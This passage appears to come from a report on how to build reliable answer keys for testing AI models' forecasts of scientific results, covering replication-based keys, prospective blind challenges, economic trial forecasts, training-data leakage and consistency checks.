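An expert with time and a library can correct many of the faults in an answer key. A physicist can settle a disputed calculation by redoing it. In HLE, reviewers corrected the answer to a question about where damage had paralyzed the eye-movement nerve, changing it from the reticular formation to the midbrain, where that nerve originates. Experts can also fix wrong units, unclear wording and questions that claim more than their source papers did. They should then check the corrections for new errors. According to *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), when researchers had a language model rewrite flawed questions from TruthfulQA, their software found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised versions.

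False findings are different because the question and the key can both match the paper, so reading it more carefully does not reveal the error. A reviewer who compares the statin question with the 2011 abstract will approve "yes". The reviewer could reject that answer after finding the 2016 trial in the later literature, but only because other researchers had enrolled 1,922 new patients.

For a test built from social science papers, this limit can matter more than all the errors an audit fixes. Suppose 40% of the findings behind a set of yes/no questions are false, which is within the range SCORE's replications suggest, and the question writers independently copied 5% of the answers incorrectly. The key is then wrong on 41% of the questions, because a copying mistake on a false finding gives the right answer. An audit that checks every question against its paper and corrects every copying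 mistake lowers the key's error rate only to 40%.

Experts may suspect that a finding is false, for example because the study was small or its result barely passed the significance threshold. Their suspicion is a good reason to move the question to the undecided group, but not to reverse the key's answer, because only a new study can settle whether the finding is true.

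## Using replications as the answer key

Replication projects have retested hundreds of published claims on new data, and a test builder can use their results as the answer key instead of the papers' conclusions. In a replication-resolved test, a model reads a published claim and gives the probability that it will replicate. The grader compares that probability with the replication's result.

For example, one psychology paper claims that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), a public forecasting competition, teams received that claim with its effect size, its p-value (0.006) and details of the article, and had to answer with a number from 0 to 1.

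### Why copying the literature stops paying

SCORE tried to replicate only positive findings, so an answer key copied from the papers would have "yes" for every claim. A model that answered "yes" every time would get a perfect score on that key but would be right only about half the time when scored against the replications.

Suppose half of a set of claims replicate. One forecaster trusts the literature and gives every claim a 90% chance of replicating. Another gives half the claims 70% and the other half 30%, and the two groups replicate at those rates. A third forecaster distrusts all the claims and gives each one 10%.

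| Forecast | Brier score against the papers | Brier score against the replications |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every claim | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 70% for half, 30% for the other half | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 10% for every claim | 0.81 | 0.41 |

The first two forecasters change places when the key changes. Doubting everything scores as badly as trusting everything.

A replication key still has errors when it is used to judge which claims are true. The earlier calculation for SCORE considered two plausible detection rates. If replications detect 90% of true findings, a key copied from the papers is wrong on about 47% of claims and a replication key on about 7%. If they detect only 70%, the figures are 31% and 22%. Nearly all of the replication key's errors are true findings that the replication missed. These figures don't account for flaws that a replication shares with the original study.

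### How well people forecast replications

Two groups collected human forecasts for SCORE. In the repliCATS project, people discussed each claim in a structured group exercise and gave probabilities, which the researchers combined. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded contracts whose value depended on the replication's result, so a contract's price served as a probability.

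The New York Times (2026) reported that the experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications. The preprint on these forecasts, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026), used a stricter sample of 37 high-powered replications. Median accuracy on that sample was 73% for the markets and 68% for the discussion groups, and both had an AUC of 0.76. The Center for Open Science gives higher figures, 76% and 78%, but these come from the best-performing metric for each method. With only 37 claims, the 73% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

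It was hard to forecast whether famous experiments would replicate. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered 28 classic studies in social psychology and decision making. Participants first estimated each study's probability of replicating in a survey, then received $50 each to trade in a market. Sixteen of the studies (57%) replicated, while the markets had predicted 70% and the surveys 65%. Each method was on the right side of 50% for 18 studies, only two more than always predicting success. The Brier score was 0.22 for the markets and 0.24 for the surveys, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

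Earlier markets had done somewhat better. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which markets were right 73% of the time but overestimated the replication rate by 14 points. The same analysis supports a much simpler forecast based only on the p-value. Original results with a p-value below 0.005 replicated 74% of the time, and other significant results only 28% of the time. Using those two rates as forecasts would have given a Brier score of about 0.20 on these studies. The rule would probably do worse on new claims, because the rates were calculated from the same studies. But it is a useful minimum standard, and a language model that can't beat it adds little to the p-value. The time-pressure claim, with p = 0.006, falls just outside the group with the higher replication rate.

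### Machine forecasts before the competition

An early statistical model, described in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), did about as well as the markets. It used simple features such as sample size, effect size and whether the effect depended on one variable or a combination of two. In a preregistered test on new studies, it was right 71% of the time, with an AUC of 0.73. Other researchers have trained models on the wording of papers. Chandrashekar and colleagues think it is still unclear whether machine-learning models can outperform markets and surveys.

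The results from SCORE were worse. Three teams built automated systems, including an artificial market in which software agents traded. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems' outputs were modestly calibrated to the experts' judgments, but that none of the systems could separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. One possible reason is that the teams designed the systems to predict the experts' assessments, not the replication results, so the systems could have learned the experts' mistakes.

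Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times that AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but would have to become much more accurate before anyone could use it alone. Combining AI with people may help. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti and colleagues (2026) found that markets with both human and software traders matched or beat markets with only software traders, with a few exceptions.

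### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science launched its competition in 2025 to see whether automated methods could do better. Teams received several hundred past replication outcomes as training data and could read the papers behind the claims. Each team could submit up to three sets of forecasts per round, and only the best set counted. The main baseline was a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. Random forecasts between 0 and 1 score about 0.33 on average.

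In the first round, ten teams forecast whether 132 claims from SCORE would replicate, while the results were still unpublished. All ten beat the random-number baseline, but none beat the constant baseline. The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports a median AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance. Teams had the p-values of many claims, so either the p-value rule worked poorly on this set or nobody used it well.

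The Center for Open Science then released the first-round outcomes as extra training data and provided 130 new claims. This time the best entry from each of the 15 teams beat 0.25. Median AUC rose to 0.66, and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The new training data probably helped, because both sets of claims came from SCORE, but seven of the teams were also new. According to the preprint, the top models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict outcomes for the same claims, depending on the comparison.

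The forecasts still overlapped a lot. In the second round, they centred on about 0.5 for claims that failed and close to 0.6 for claims that replicated. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated forecasts a workable way to evaluate research.

The third round used claims from a different source, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior. Fifteen teams forecast 46 claims, of which 41 had completed replications. Only eight teams beat the baseline.

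| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap in replication rate between the top and bottom fifths of forecasts | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

These results don't measure how well language models forecast replications, because the rules allowed any automated method, including language models and agents, and the Center's accounts of the three rounds don't identify which entries used language models. The teams must publish descriptions of their methods when the competition ends, which should make a comparison possible.

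### Why scores got worse in the third round

The Center for Open Science analysed the third round by splitting the Brier score into three parts. To do this, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. For each group, let v be its share of all forecasts, f the stated probability and r the group's replication rate. Let r̄ be the replication rate of all the claims together. Then

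Brier score = r̄(1 − r̄) − sum of v(r − r̄)² + sum of v(f − r)²

- The first part is uncertainty, which is highest when half the claims replicate. It depends only on the claims, not on the forecaster.
- The second part is resolution, which is high when the groups replicate at very different rates. It lowers the score, so more is better.
- The third part is calibration error. It raises the score, so less is better.

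Suppose half of all claims replicate. A forecaster gives half the claims a 70% chance of replicating and the other half 30%, and the two groups replicate at rates of 65% and 35%. Uncertainty is 0.25, resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225 and calibration error is 0.05² = 0.0025, so the Brier score is 0.25 − 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.23. If the forecaster had given the same two groups 95% and 5%, resolution would be the same, but calibration error would be 0.09 and the score 0.32. A model can therefore rank claims fairly well and still score worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which gets 0.25, because it is overconfident.

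Lower resolution explains some of the third-round decline. Uncertainty does not, because it was almost the same in every round (0.249, 0.247 and 0.249). In the second round, the fifth of claims with the highest forecasts replicated 78% of the time and the fifth with the lowest 33%. In the third round, these rates were 61% and 29%. The Center calls this drop modest, but resolution depends on squared differences, so it shrinks faster than the gap between the two groups. Together they contributed about 0.020 to resolution in the second round and 0.010 in the third.

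Calibration also got worse, especially for the most confident forecasts, where far fewer claims replicated than the teams had predicted. Only 46% of the new claims replicated, and the Center suggests that teams were used to earlier rates of 52% and 55%. If every forecast is 9 points too high, calibration error rises by about 0.09², or 0.008.

Together, these two changes would move an otherwise well-calibrated forecaster from about 0.23 to about 0.25. That could explain why teams ended up on both sides of the baseline, but not the several much higher scores, which were probably due to overconfidence. Models trained on SCORE outcomes may also have learned patterns that don't hold in health research.

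### Agents and simulations that run the replication

In ReplicatorBench, an agent carries out the replication instead of forecasting its result. The test uses 39 SCORE studies, of which 20 replicated and 19 did not. Nguyen and colleagues divided the work into three stages:

- **Extraction.** The agent records the paper's claim, data and methods, then searches the web for new data.
- **Generation.** It writes a plan and runs the analysis.
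- **Interpretation.** It compares the result with a fixed criterion and decides whether the claim replicated.

Finding data was the weakest step. Among the 19 studies whose replication data were on the web, GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 and every required source for three. The researchers gave every agent the correct data for the later stages so that a failed search would not affect the rest of the test.

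GPT-5 reached the same conclusion as the human replicators in 30 of the 39 studies (77%). The older o3 did so in 26, GPT-4o in 24 and GPT-5-mini in 19. Much stronger models have appeared since. o3's final conclusion was wrong in a third of the studies, even though a grading model gave it about 95 points out of 100 for both execution and interpretation. In this comparison, the agents had to translate the human teams' code into Python, and a small mistake in translation could change the result. GPT-5 agreed with the human teams less often when it had to write the code itself.

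An agent that always sided with the original paper would match the answer key in only 20 of the 39 studies, so it would not score well by repeating the literature. But the answer key is the human team's conclusion, so an agent could lose a point for avoiding an error that the team made in its analysis.

Simulated participants are a cheaper substitute for new data. In the study of 14 Many Labs 2 experiments, Saynova and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated responses for each experimental setup and applied the same statistical tests as the human replication. Their headline result was an F1 score of 77% for Mistral 7B, on the 11 experiments where it gave usable answers. F1 does not count correctly identified failed replications. Seven of the 11 experiments had replicated with people, so a model that answered "replicates" every time would have scored 78%. The simulation was right on 8 of the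 11, one more than that model would have been.

The simulations estimated effect sizes poorly. At low randomness settings, the simulated participants gave such similar answers that 12 estimated effects were larger than 4 standard deviations, and one reached 21.6. No effect in Many Labs 2 was larger than 2 standard deviations, in either the original studies or the human replications.

### Where a replication key falls short

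The answer key depends on how its builder defines a successful replication. Success rates in SCORE ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 criteria, and Tyner and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.51 between pairs of criteria. A forecaster who gave every claim a 75% chance of replicating would have a Brier score of 0.19 under the most lenient criterion, 0.32 under the usual significance criterion and 0.42 under the strictest. Each forecasting question therefore has to state which criterion applies.

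Most of these tests are also small. If a model is right on 65% of 41 claims, the margin of error is about 15 points, so its true accuracy could be from 50% to 80%. Brier scores are imprecise too. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% for some claims and 30% for the others has an expected score of 0.21, but on 41 claims the actual score could easily fall between 0.15 and 0.27. That range includes both the competition's baseline and its target of 0.20. Counting only the best of three entries also favours the teams, since one may just be lucky.

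The markets on classic experiments show how unstable results from small samples can be. The correlation between market prices and outcomes was 0.08 for the 12 studies in the first set and 0.56 for the 16 in the second. Chandrashekar and colleagues think this difference may be due to chance.

Cost and convenience influence which claims get replicated, as they did in SCORE. ReplicatorBench covers an even narrower set, because Nguyen and colleagues kept only studies with complete materials and a claim that one quantitative check could settle. Good results on such claims are weak evidence that a model can judge expensive research, such as a ten-year clinical trial. SCORE also left out papers that reported no effect, so a test built from its replications can't measure whether a model recognises a real effect that a paper missed.

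### Larger replications, effect sizes and graded keys

Larger replications would miss fewer true findings. One experiment in Many Labs 2 tested whether people are more willing to travel 20 minutes for a $20 discount when the item is cheap. The original study had 181 participants, and the replication had 7,228. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 participants, the median in SCORE, will detect it about 65% of the time, while one with 7,228 will almost always do so. Running the study at many sites also shows whether the effect varies from place to place.

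But 7,228 participants would be enough for 13 replications of SCORE's median size. For ranking models, 13 somewhat unreliable answers are usually better than one very reliable answer, as Dorner and Hardt found for human labels, provided the errors in the answers are unrelated to the models' errors. The single large replication is better for finding out whether a particular claim is true.

A test can also require the model to predict the size of the effect in the replication. Suppose a paper reports a correlation of 0.25 and a replication with 545 participants finds 0.10. The new result is statistically significant, so a yes/no key counts it as a success, and a model that simply accepted the paper's result gets full credit. If the model has to predict the number, it loses points for copying the paper's 0.25. Scoring the predicted number also avoids the sharp cutoff at p = 0.05.

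Chandrashekar and colleagues recommend that replicators always report the new effect relative to the original one, as well as its significance. They could not do this for all 28 classics because some original effect sizes were missing. Relative effects are also hard to predict. The 2019 statistical model's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the relative effects in its preregistered test.

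A graded key replaces "yes" and "no" with the probability that a claim is true, given both the original study and the replication. If k is that probability and m is the model's forecast, the expected Brier score is

(m − k)² + k(1 − k)

which is lowest when m equals k. The earlier calculation for SCORE gave a claim that fails to replicate between an 11% and a 41% chance of being true. If k is 41%, a model that says 40% scores 0.24 and a model that says 0% scores 0.41. An ordinary key would give the second model a perfect score. The drawback is that k depends on assumptions about the replication's power and the share of findings that are true, so the builder should report scores for several values of k.

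None of these changes helps if the model has already seen the result. Many Labs 2 appeared in 2018, years before the models that Saynova and colleagues tested, and SCORE published its replications in April 2026. A model trained on those papers could score well from memory. ReplicatorBench agents can search the web during the first stage and might find the published replication. Teams in the third round of the Challenge already had the outcomes of the first two, so those 262 claims can no longer serve as a fresh test.

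## Scoring predictions made before the result exists

Prospective tests collect forecasts before the result exists. This prevents leakage, in which a model has already seen the answer or hints of it.

### The procedure

A strict prospective test has four steps:

1. The testers freeze the model, the prompt and the questions. Each question names the treatment, the people or materials, the outcome, the date of measurement and the analysis.
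2. They record the forecasts where nobody can change them.
3. Researchers run the study and release the result, whatever it is.
4. The testers score the forecasts by a rule they fixed at the start, which also covers cancelled studies and results that don't quite fit the question.

Fixing the rule in advance stops testers from choosing a flattering measure afterwards. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 336 small machine-learning experiments run to find out whether a written explanation of a planned change helps a model forecast its effect. The researchers froze the forecasts and decision rules before opening the results. In one set of 72 experiments, explanations reduced the gap between two forecasts of the same experiment by 64.5%, but average error hardly changed (0.0204 against 0.0206). None of the three sets met the criterion the researchers had chosen in advance.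 A team that chose its measure after seeing the results could have reported the closer agreement as a success.

Questions must also be specific, because a vague prediction is easy to fulfil. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), models proposed five research ideas at a time, and a grading model checked whether similar papers appeared over the next few months. With one prompting method, at least one of the five ideas matched a later paper 95% of the time for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 76% for the larger GPT-4.1. A separate assessment that did not use the outcomes found that Qwen2.5's ideas were broader, though the study could not determine how much of its lead came from this breadth.

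Waiting for results takes months or years, so researchers often use results released after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data is supposed to end. This design is weaker than waiting because the result is already public when the model answers, so the test works only if the cutoff is accurate and no hint of the result appeared earlier. The testers can also see the results before they decide which questions to keep.

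### Blind challenges

Protein researchers have run blind tests since 1994. Every two years, the organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) collect the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose three-dimensional structures laboratories have just worked out but not released, or will soon work out. Teams submit predicted structures by a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with the measured ones. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which could not have looked up the answers, came close to experimental accuracy on most of the proteins.

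CASP also has an unusually good answer key. A well-determined structure leaves little doubt about where most of the atoms are, and journal editors have no reason to prefer one shape over another.

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on hidden results from a wider range of laboratory work. An agent reads how a set of experiments was set up and has up to eight hours, with a computer and web search, to rank them by a measured outcome such as the yield of a reaction. Its score is the rank correlation between its ranking and the measurements, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. One hundred public tasks come from published papers, and another 16 from experiments that partner laboratories had run but never released.

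On the public tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 0.48. But its provider's safety filter blocked most of the biology, chemistry and medicine tasks, and only 44 of its runs counted. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.43 at its better setting. On the private tasks, the 11 setups with enough completed runs averaged between 0.21 and 0.41.

If the agents had mostly been finding or remembering published answers, their scores should have dropped on the private tasks. Six of the 11 setups scored higher there and five scored lower. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because there are few private tasks and they cover different subjects. In 42% of the public runs, the agent wrote in its report that it had recalled some relevant results.

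Agents' scores depended heavily on what the laboratory measured. Every setup scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking ten battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, but none scored above 0.07 when ranking electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they can withstand.

The agents' rankings also matched each other (0.52) better than they matched the measurements (0.33), partly because agents tended to assume that an outcome rises or falls steadily with temperature or concentration. Tu and colleagues avoided experiments where that is true, so the assumption may do less harm in ordinary research. But a shared assumption like this could earn points on an answer key copied from papers, while scoring against new measurements gives no credit for it.

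The private tasks prevent leakage as long as the laboratories keep the results secret. They don't fully prevent hindsight, because experts wrote the tasks after seeing the measurements and could have picked comparisons with clear results.

### Forecasting economic trials

Economists often register a trial publicly before running it, describing the treatments and outcomes they plan to study. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) used these registrations to write forecasting questions. This was the weaker design because the results were already public when the models answered.

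Vivalt found 39 papers that first reported results in 2026 and had detailed enough registrations. Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the registrations alone, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. One question asks by how many percentage points a group of pricing offers will change the chance that a visitor to a shop buys something. Most of the questions were discarded.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
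| Written from the registrations | 14,103 |
| Matched to a number in the paper | 5,307 |
| Number could be converted to standard deviations | 3,171 |
| Number was a treatment effect | 3,068 |
| Question and result were close enough in content | 1,519 |
| Kept after removing 60 questions of a special type | 1,459 |

The final set comes from 36 papers. Models answered without web access, and Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after that model's cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a school test where the standard deviation is 100. The next table gives mean squared errors, with each paper weighted equally.

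| Forecast | All 862 questions | The 538 with standard errors | The same 538, minus sampling variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0236 | 0.0145 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0414 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0474 | 0.0383 |

The last two columns show why the sampling variance matters. On the 538 questions, subtracting it reduces Astra's error, relative to the error from always predicting zero, from half to 38%. The 0.0145 is not comparable with the 0.0213 in the first column because the two figures cover different questions.

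Always predicting zero is a fairly strong baseline because most of the effects are small, so Astra's lead over it is a real achievement. Astra's forecasts were also about the right size. The line of best fit between them and the reported effects had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal. GPT-4's earlier predictions for survey experiments, by contrast, were about twice the real effects. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 75% to 83% of the time.

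The study can't show which of the newer models is best. On the same 862 questions, GPT-5.5 had an error of 0.0233 and Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.0226. Astra's error ranges from 0.018 to 0.022 depending on which single paper is left out, so the gaps between the models are too small to interpret. Questions from the same trial tend to succeed or fail together, so 862 questions from 21 papers are much less informative than 862 separate trials.

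### Outcomes that never get reported

Fewer than four in ten of Vivalt's questions matched a number in a paper. Many of the missing answers are probably harmless, since a registration can imply hundreds of combinations of outcome, subgroup and date that nobody would report in a paper. But if authors are more likely to leave out disappointing results, the answers that remain will exaggerate the effects.

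Suppose a trial has ten planned outcomes. The treatment raises five of them by 0.20 standard deviations and has no effect on the other five. The paper reports all five outcomes that rose but only two of the others. One forecaster, who can't tell which outcomes will respond, predicts the true average of 0.10 for each. Another predicts 0.14, the average of the reported effects.

| Forecast for every outcome | Squared error on the 7 reported outcomes | Squared error on all 10 |
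|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.14 | 0.0082 | 0.0118 |

A forecaster who has learned what papers leave out will score better on the reported outcomes than one who hasn't, but worse on the full set. Scoring only the reported outcomes would also make a forecaster who always predicted zero look worse than they should.

Vivalt notes that the findings apply only to reported results that fit the questions. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials, where selective reporting may be less of a problem. However, the search covered only trials that had produced a paper, so it missed any that researchers gave up on after a null result. For a stricter test, the builder would start from the trial registrations, follow every trial to its end, and ask the researchers for the estimates they left out. At the least, the builder should publish the share of questions that never got an answer.

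### Checking whether a model has seen the answer

Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures of each result and dropped the whole paper if any turned up. Results had appeared in seminar abstracts, presentation slides, a programme report and possibly a remark in the press. The models also had to say whether they remembered a result. They reported remembering results from some of the excluded papers but from none of the 39 that remained, so the question has some value.

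A leaked paper would probably be among those a model forecast best, so Vivalt removed the best-forecast papers one after another, up to about half the sample. Every model still did better than predicting the average effect in the remaining papers. Some registrations included results from pilot studies, which could also help a forecaster. Removing those papers cut Astra's questions from 862 to 251, but its error was still 0.023, against 0.044 for always predicting zero.

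The weakest point is the cutoff date. Astra's stated cutoff is April 30, 2026, and Vivalt used papers from May onwards, leaving no gap. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing about later events, but when told its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents to November 15. It might have guessed, because newspapers in October had discussed a November visit. Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a few months between the cutoff and the first question, or using only events after the model's release.

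A model can benefit from even a faint memory of a result. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe leakage as a pull towards the outcome. If a memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, the error shrinks to 1 − w times its original size, and the Brier score falls to (1 − w)² times its original value. Suppose a model with no memory of the result would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score would be 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09. This reduction is three-quarters of what the model would gain from knowing the answer.

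Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on news-style documents about 988 questions. The two sets of documents were the same, except that only one set stated the outcomes. A single document that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063.

A common check for leakage, whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than after, is unreliable because models also do worse on later events as their knowledge gets stale. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved after their cutoffs. Four of the models still did significantly better on the older questions, although they could not have memorised any of the answers.

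A sudden jump at the cutoff is better evidence, because general knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie found such a jump for GPT-5.5. Its advantage over forecasts that related models had made in real time was 0.078 larger on questions that resolved in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than on questions that resolved in the 90 days after. The jump also suggests that the stated cutoff is roughly right, which supports Vivalt's decision to test GPT-5.5 on papers from January 2026.

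Another approach is to give the model so little information that only memory could help. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, named a quarter of a year and asked models whether the US economy had grown by more than 2% in it. They compared ordinary models with models trained only on text written before a fixed date. Even models that could not have known most of the answers reached an AUC of up to 0.64, perhaps because some eras had more growth than others, so an AUC above 0.5 does not prove memory. Six of seven ordinary models still beat a series of models that could not know the outcomes. A builder could test for leaked trials by giving a model only a trial's title and comparing its answers with those of a model trained before the trial ended.

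### Lessons from forecasts of world events

Researchers have more experience with forecasts of elections, wars and prices, and several of the problems they found apply to science. One is that the date of a test can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the test's builders scored it in 2025 can deduce "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. A question about whether a trial will report a benefit by 2030 would also have it if a builder included the question in 2026 because the answer was already known. Builders can avoid this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the scoring date.

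Questions written from news reports have a related fault, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues cite a question that nobody would have asked beforehand, about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

Search engines can reveal information about later events even when the user restricts results to earlier dates. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about its virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Some pages also carry old dates but contain newer text. In science, a search restricted to older papers could favour those that later proved important.

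Whoever decides what happened can also be wrong. Paleka and colleagues report that the betting site Polymarket has settled questions incorrectly several times, and that an automated system for checking answers made mistakes on 1% to 5% of questions. These mistakes do the most damage under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the recorded outcome. Suppose an event is certain, but the answer key is wrong 5% of the time. A forecaster who says 99.9% has an expected penalty of 0.35, compared with 0.20 for one who says 95%. As with the Brier score, forecasters get a better expected score if they allow for errors in the key.

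Vivalt's questions have the same weakness. A paper may measure an outcome at a different time or in a slightly different group than the registration planned. Vivalt removed questions that clearly did not match the paper's result but kept some where reviewers could not settle whether they matched. The reviewers did not see the forecasts, so they could not favour a model, but some forecasts may still have been scored against the answer to a different question.

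For events that are still undecided, testers sometimes use betting-market prices as provisional answers. Paleka and colleagues say that ForecastBench, a large continuing test of AI forecasters, has done this. A model can then get a perfect score by copying the price. If the price implies 60% and the true probability is 80%, a model that predicts 80% has a squared error of 0.04 against the price, while a model that copies the price has an error of zero. When both are scored on the actual outcome, the model that predicts 80% has the lower expected squared error, or Brier score, at 0.16 compared with 0.20.

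Copying an available estimate can beat forecasting even when predictions are scored against known outcomes. Many forecasters in ForecastBench see a recent market price along with the question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. They would have scored 71 by repeating the price. A test that shows models a published effect should likewise report the score for copying it.

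### Checks that need no answer key

Some errors can be found before the result is known, because a model's probabilities must be consistent with each other. If a model gives a treatment a 60% chance of working and a 50% chance of not working, at least one of the numbers is wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models on ten consistency rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured each violation by the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the model's probabilities. The treatment example scores about 0.01, their threshold for a failed check.

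A tester can check whether a model's predictions about a research finding are consistent without running a replication. Suppose the model assigns the finding a 50% chance of being true, and assigns a replication a 90% chance of success if the finding is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The model must then assign the replication a 47.5% overall chance of success (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05). If it assigns 70%, its answers contradict each other.

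More consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores. For some rules about conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and Brier score was above 0.9, but consistency on other rules was a poor guide to the score. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites but fails a check on conditional probabilities. If one event has a 50% chance, and a second has a 50% chance given the first, the chance of both happening must be 25%.

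Consistency can't replace an answer key, because a model's forecasts can be consistent with one another and still be inaccurate. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the rules, the forecasts did no better on the other rules and were no more accurate. The checks are most useful for finding careless forecasts about results that are years away. The researchers have released 3,000 checks for questions that resolve in 2028.

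### Models against expert forecasters

The best models now seem to forecast world events about as well as the best people. The usual comparison is with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier ForecastBench update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were ahead of GPT-4.5, then the best model tested. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked higher than the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often involve unusual one-off events.

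But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the people and the newer systems answered different questions, and comparing them relies on a statistical adjustment. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to comparing improving machines with a single old measurement of human ability. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. On another platform, Metaculus, professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Parity on ForecastBench is therefore likely but not certain.

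ForecastBench is also a weak test of predicting experiments. Paleka, Goel and colleagues reproduce a breakdown from ForecastBench's creators in which only 259 of 6,402 questions (4%) concerned science and technology, while more than half concerned security and defence. Vivalt's trials and the private laboratory tasks are closer to scientific forecasting, but neither study had experts answer the same questions.

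### Forecasting a study and its replication

Collecting predictions before the result exists prevents leakage. It also keeps hindsight out of the choice of questions if the testers write them before the study. But the study can still be wrong. Such a test on the 2011 statin study would have rewarded models for predicting a benefit that was probably due to bias.

A stronger design collects two forecasts before either result exists, one for the study and one for a planned replication. A cardiologist who understood the bias could have predicted a large difference in the hospital records and none in a randomised trial. A model that does not correct for the bias would predict a benefit in both. Their first forecasts would be identical, so only their forecasts for the replication would score differently.

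Having two results for each claim also makes the key more reliable. Suppose half the claims in a test are true, and each study detects 80% of true effects and supports 2.5% of false claims by chance. A key based on single studies is then wrong for 11% of the claims. The study and its replication agree on 82% of the claims, and the key is wrong for 2.5% of those. When they disagree, the claim is true in 87% of cases, so a graded key could record it as 0.87. These figures assume that the two studies don't share a bias, which is a good reason to use a different and stronger method for the second.

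For numerical forecasts, a second study makes it possible to remove noise without knowing any standard errors. If m is the forecast, t the true effect, and y₁ and y₂ the two results, then

average of (m − y₁)(m − y₂) = (m − t)²

as long as the errors in the two results are unrelated and average zero. If a model predicts 0.30 and the studies find 0.15 and 0.05, the product is 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375. A single product is unreliable, and it is negative when the forecast lies between the two results, so testers would have to average over many claims.

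The researchers must commit to the replication before they see the first result. If they replicate only significant findings, the first estimates will be inflated. A model that predicts the inflated average will then have an expected error of zero, the same as a model that predicts the truth.

The design roughly doubles the cost of each question. If the only aim is to rank models, the money is usually better spent on other claims, as with larger replications. The second study is worth paying for when first studies may share the literature's biases, or when people will act on the individual answers.

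The delay is harder to accept. One trial in Vivalt's sample studied news reading during Brazil's 2022 election, and its results appeared in 2026. A model frozen before that election would predate ChatGPT, and a replication started after the first result would add more years. Researchers could save time by running the original study and the replication at once, or by choosing quick experiments such as chemical screens and online surveys. They could also keep finished results secret and use them to test each new model, as Tu and colleagues do, but other scientists and patients would wait longer for the findings.
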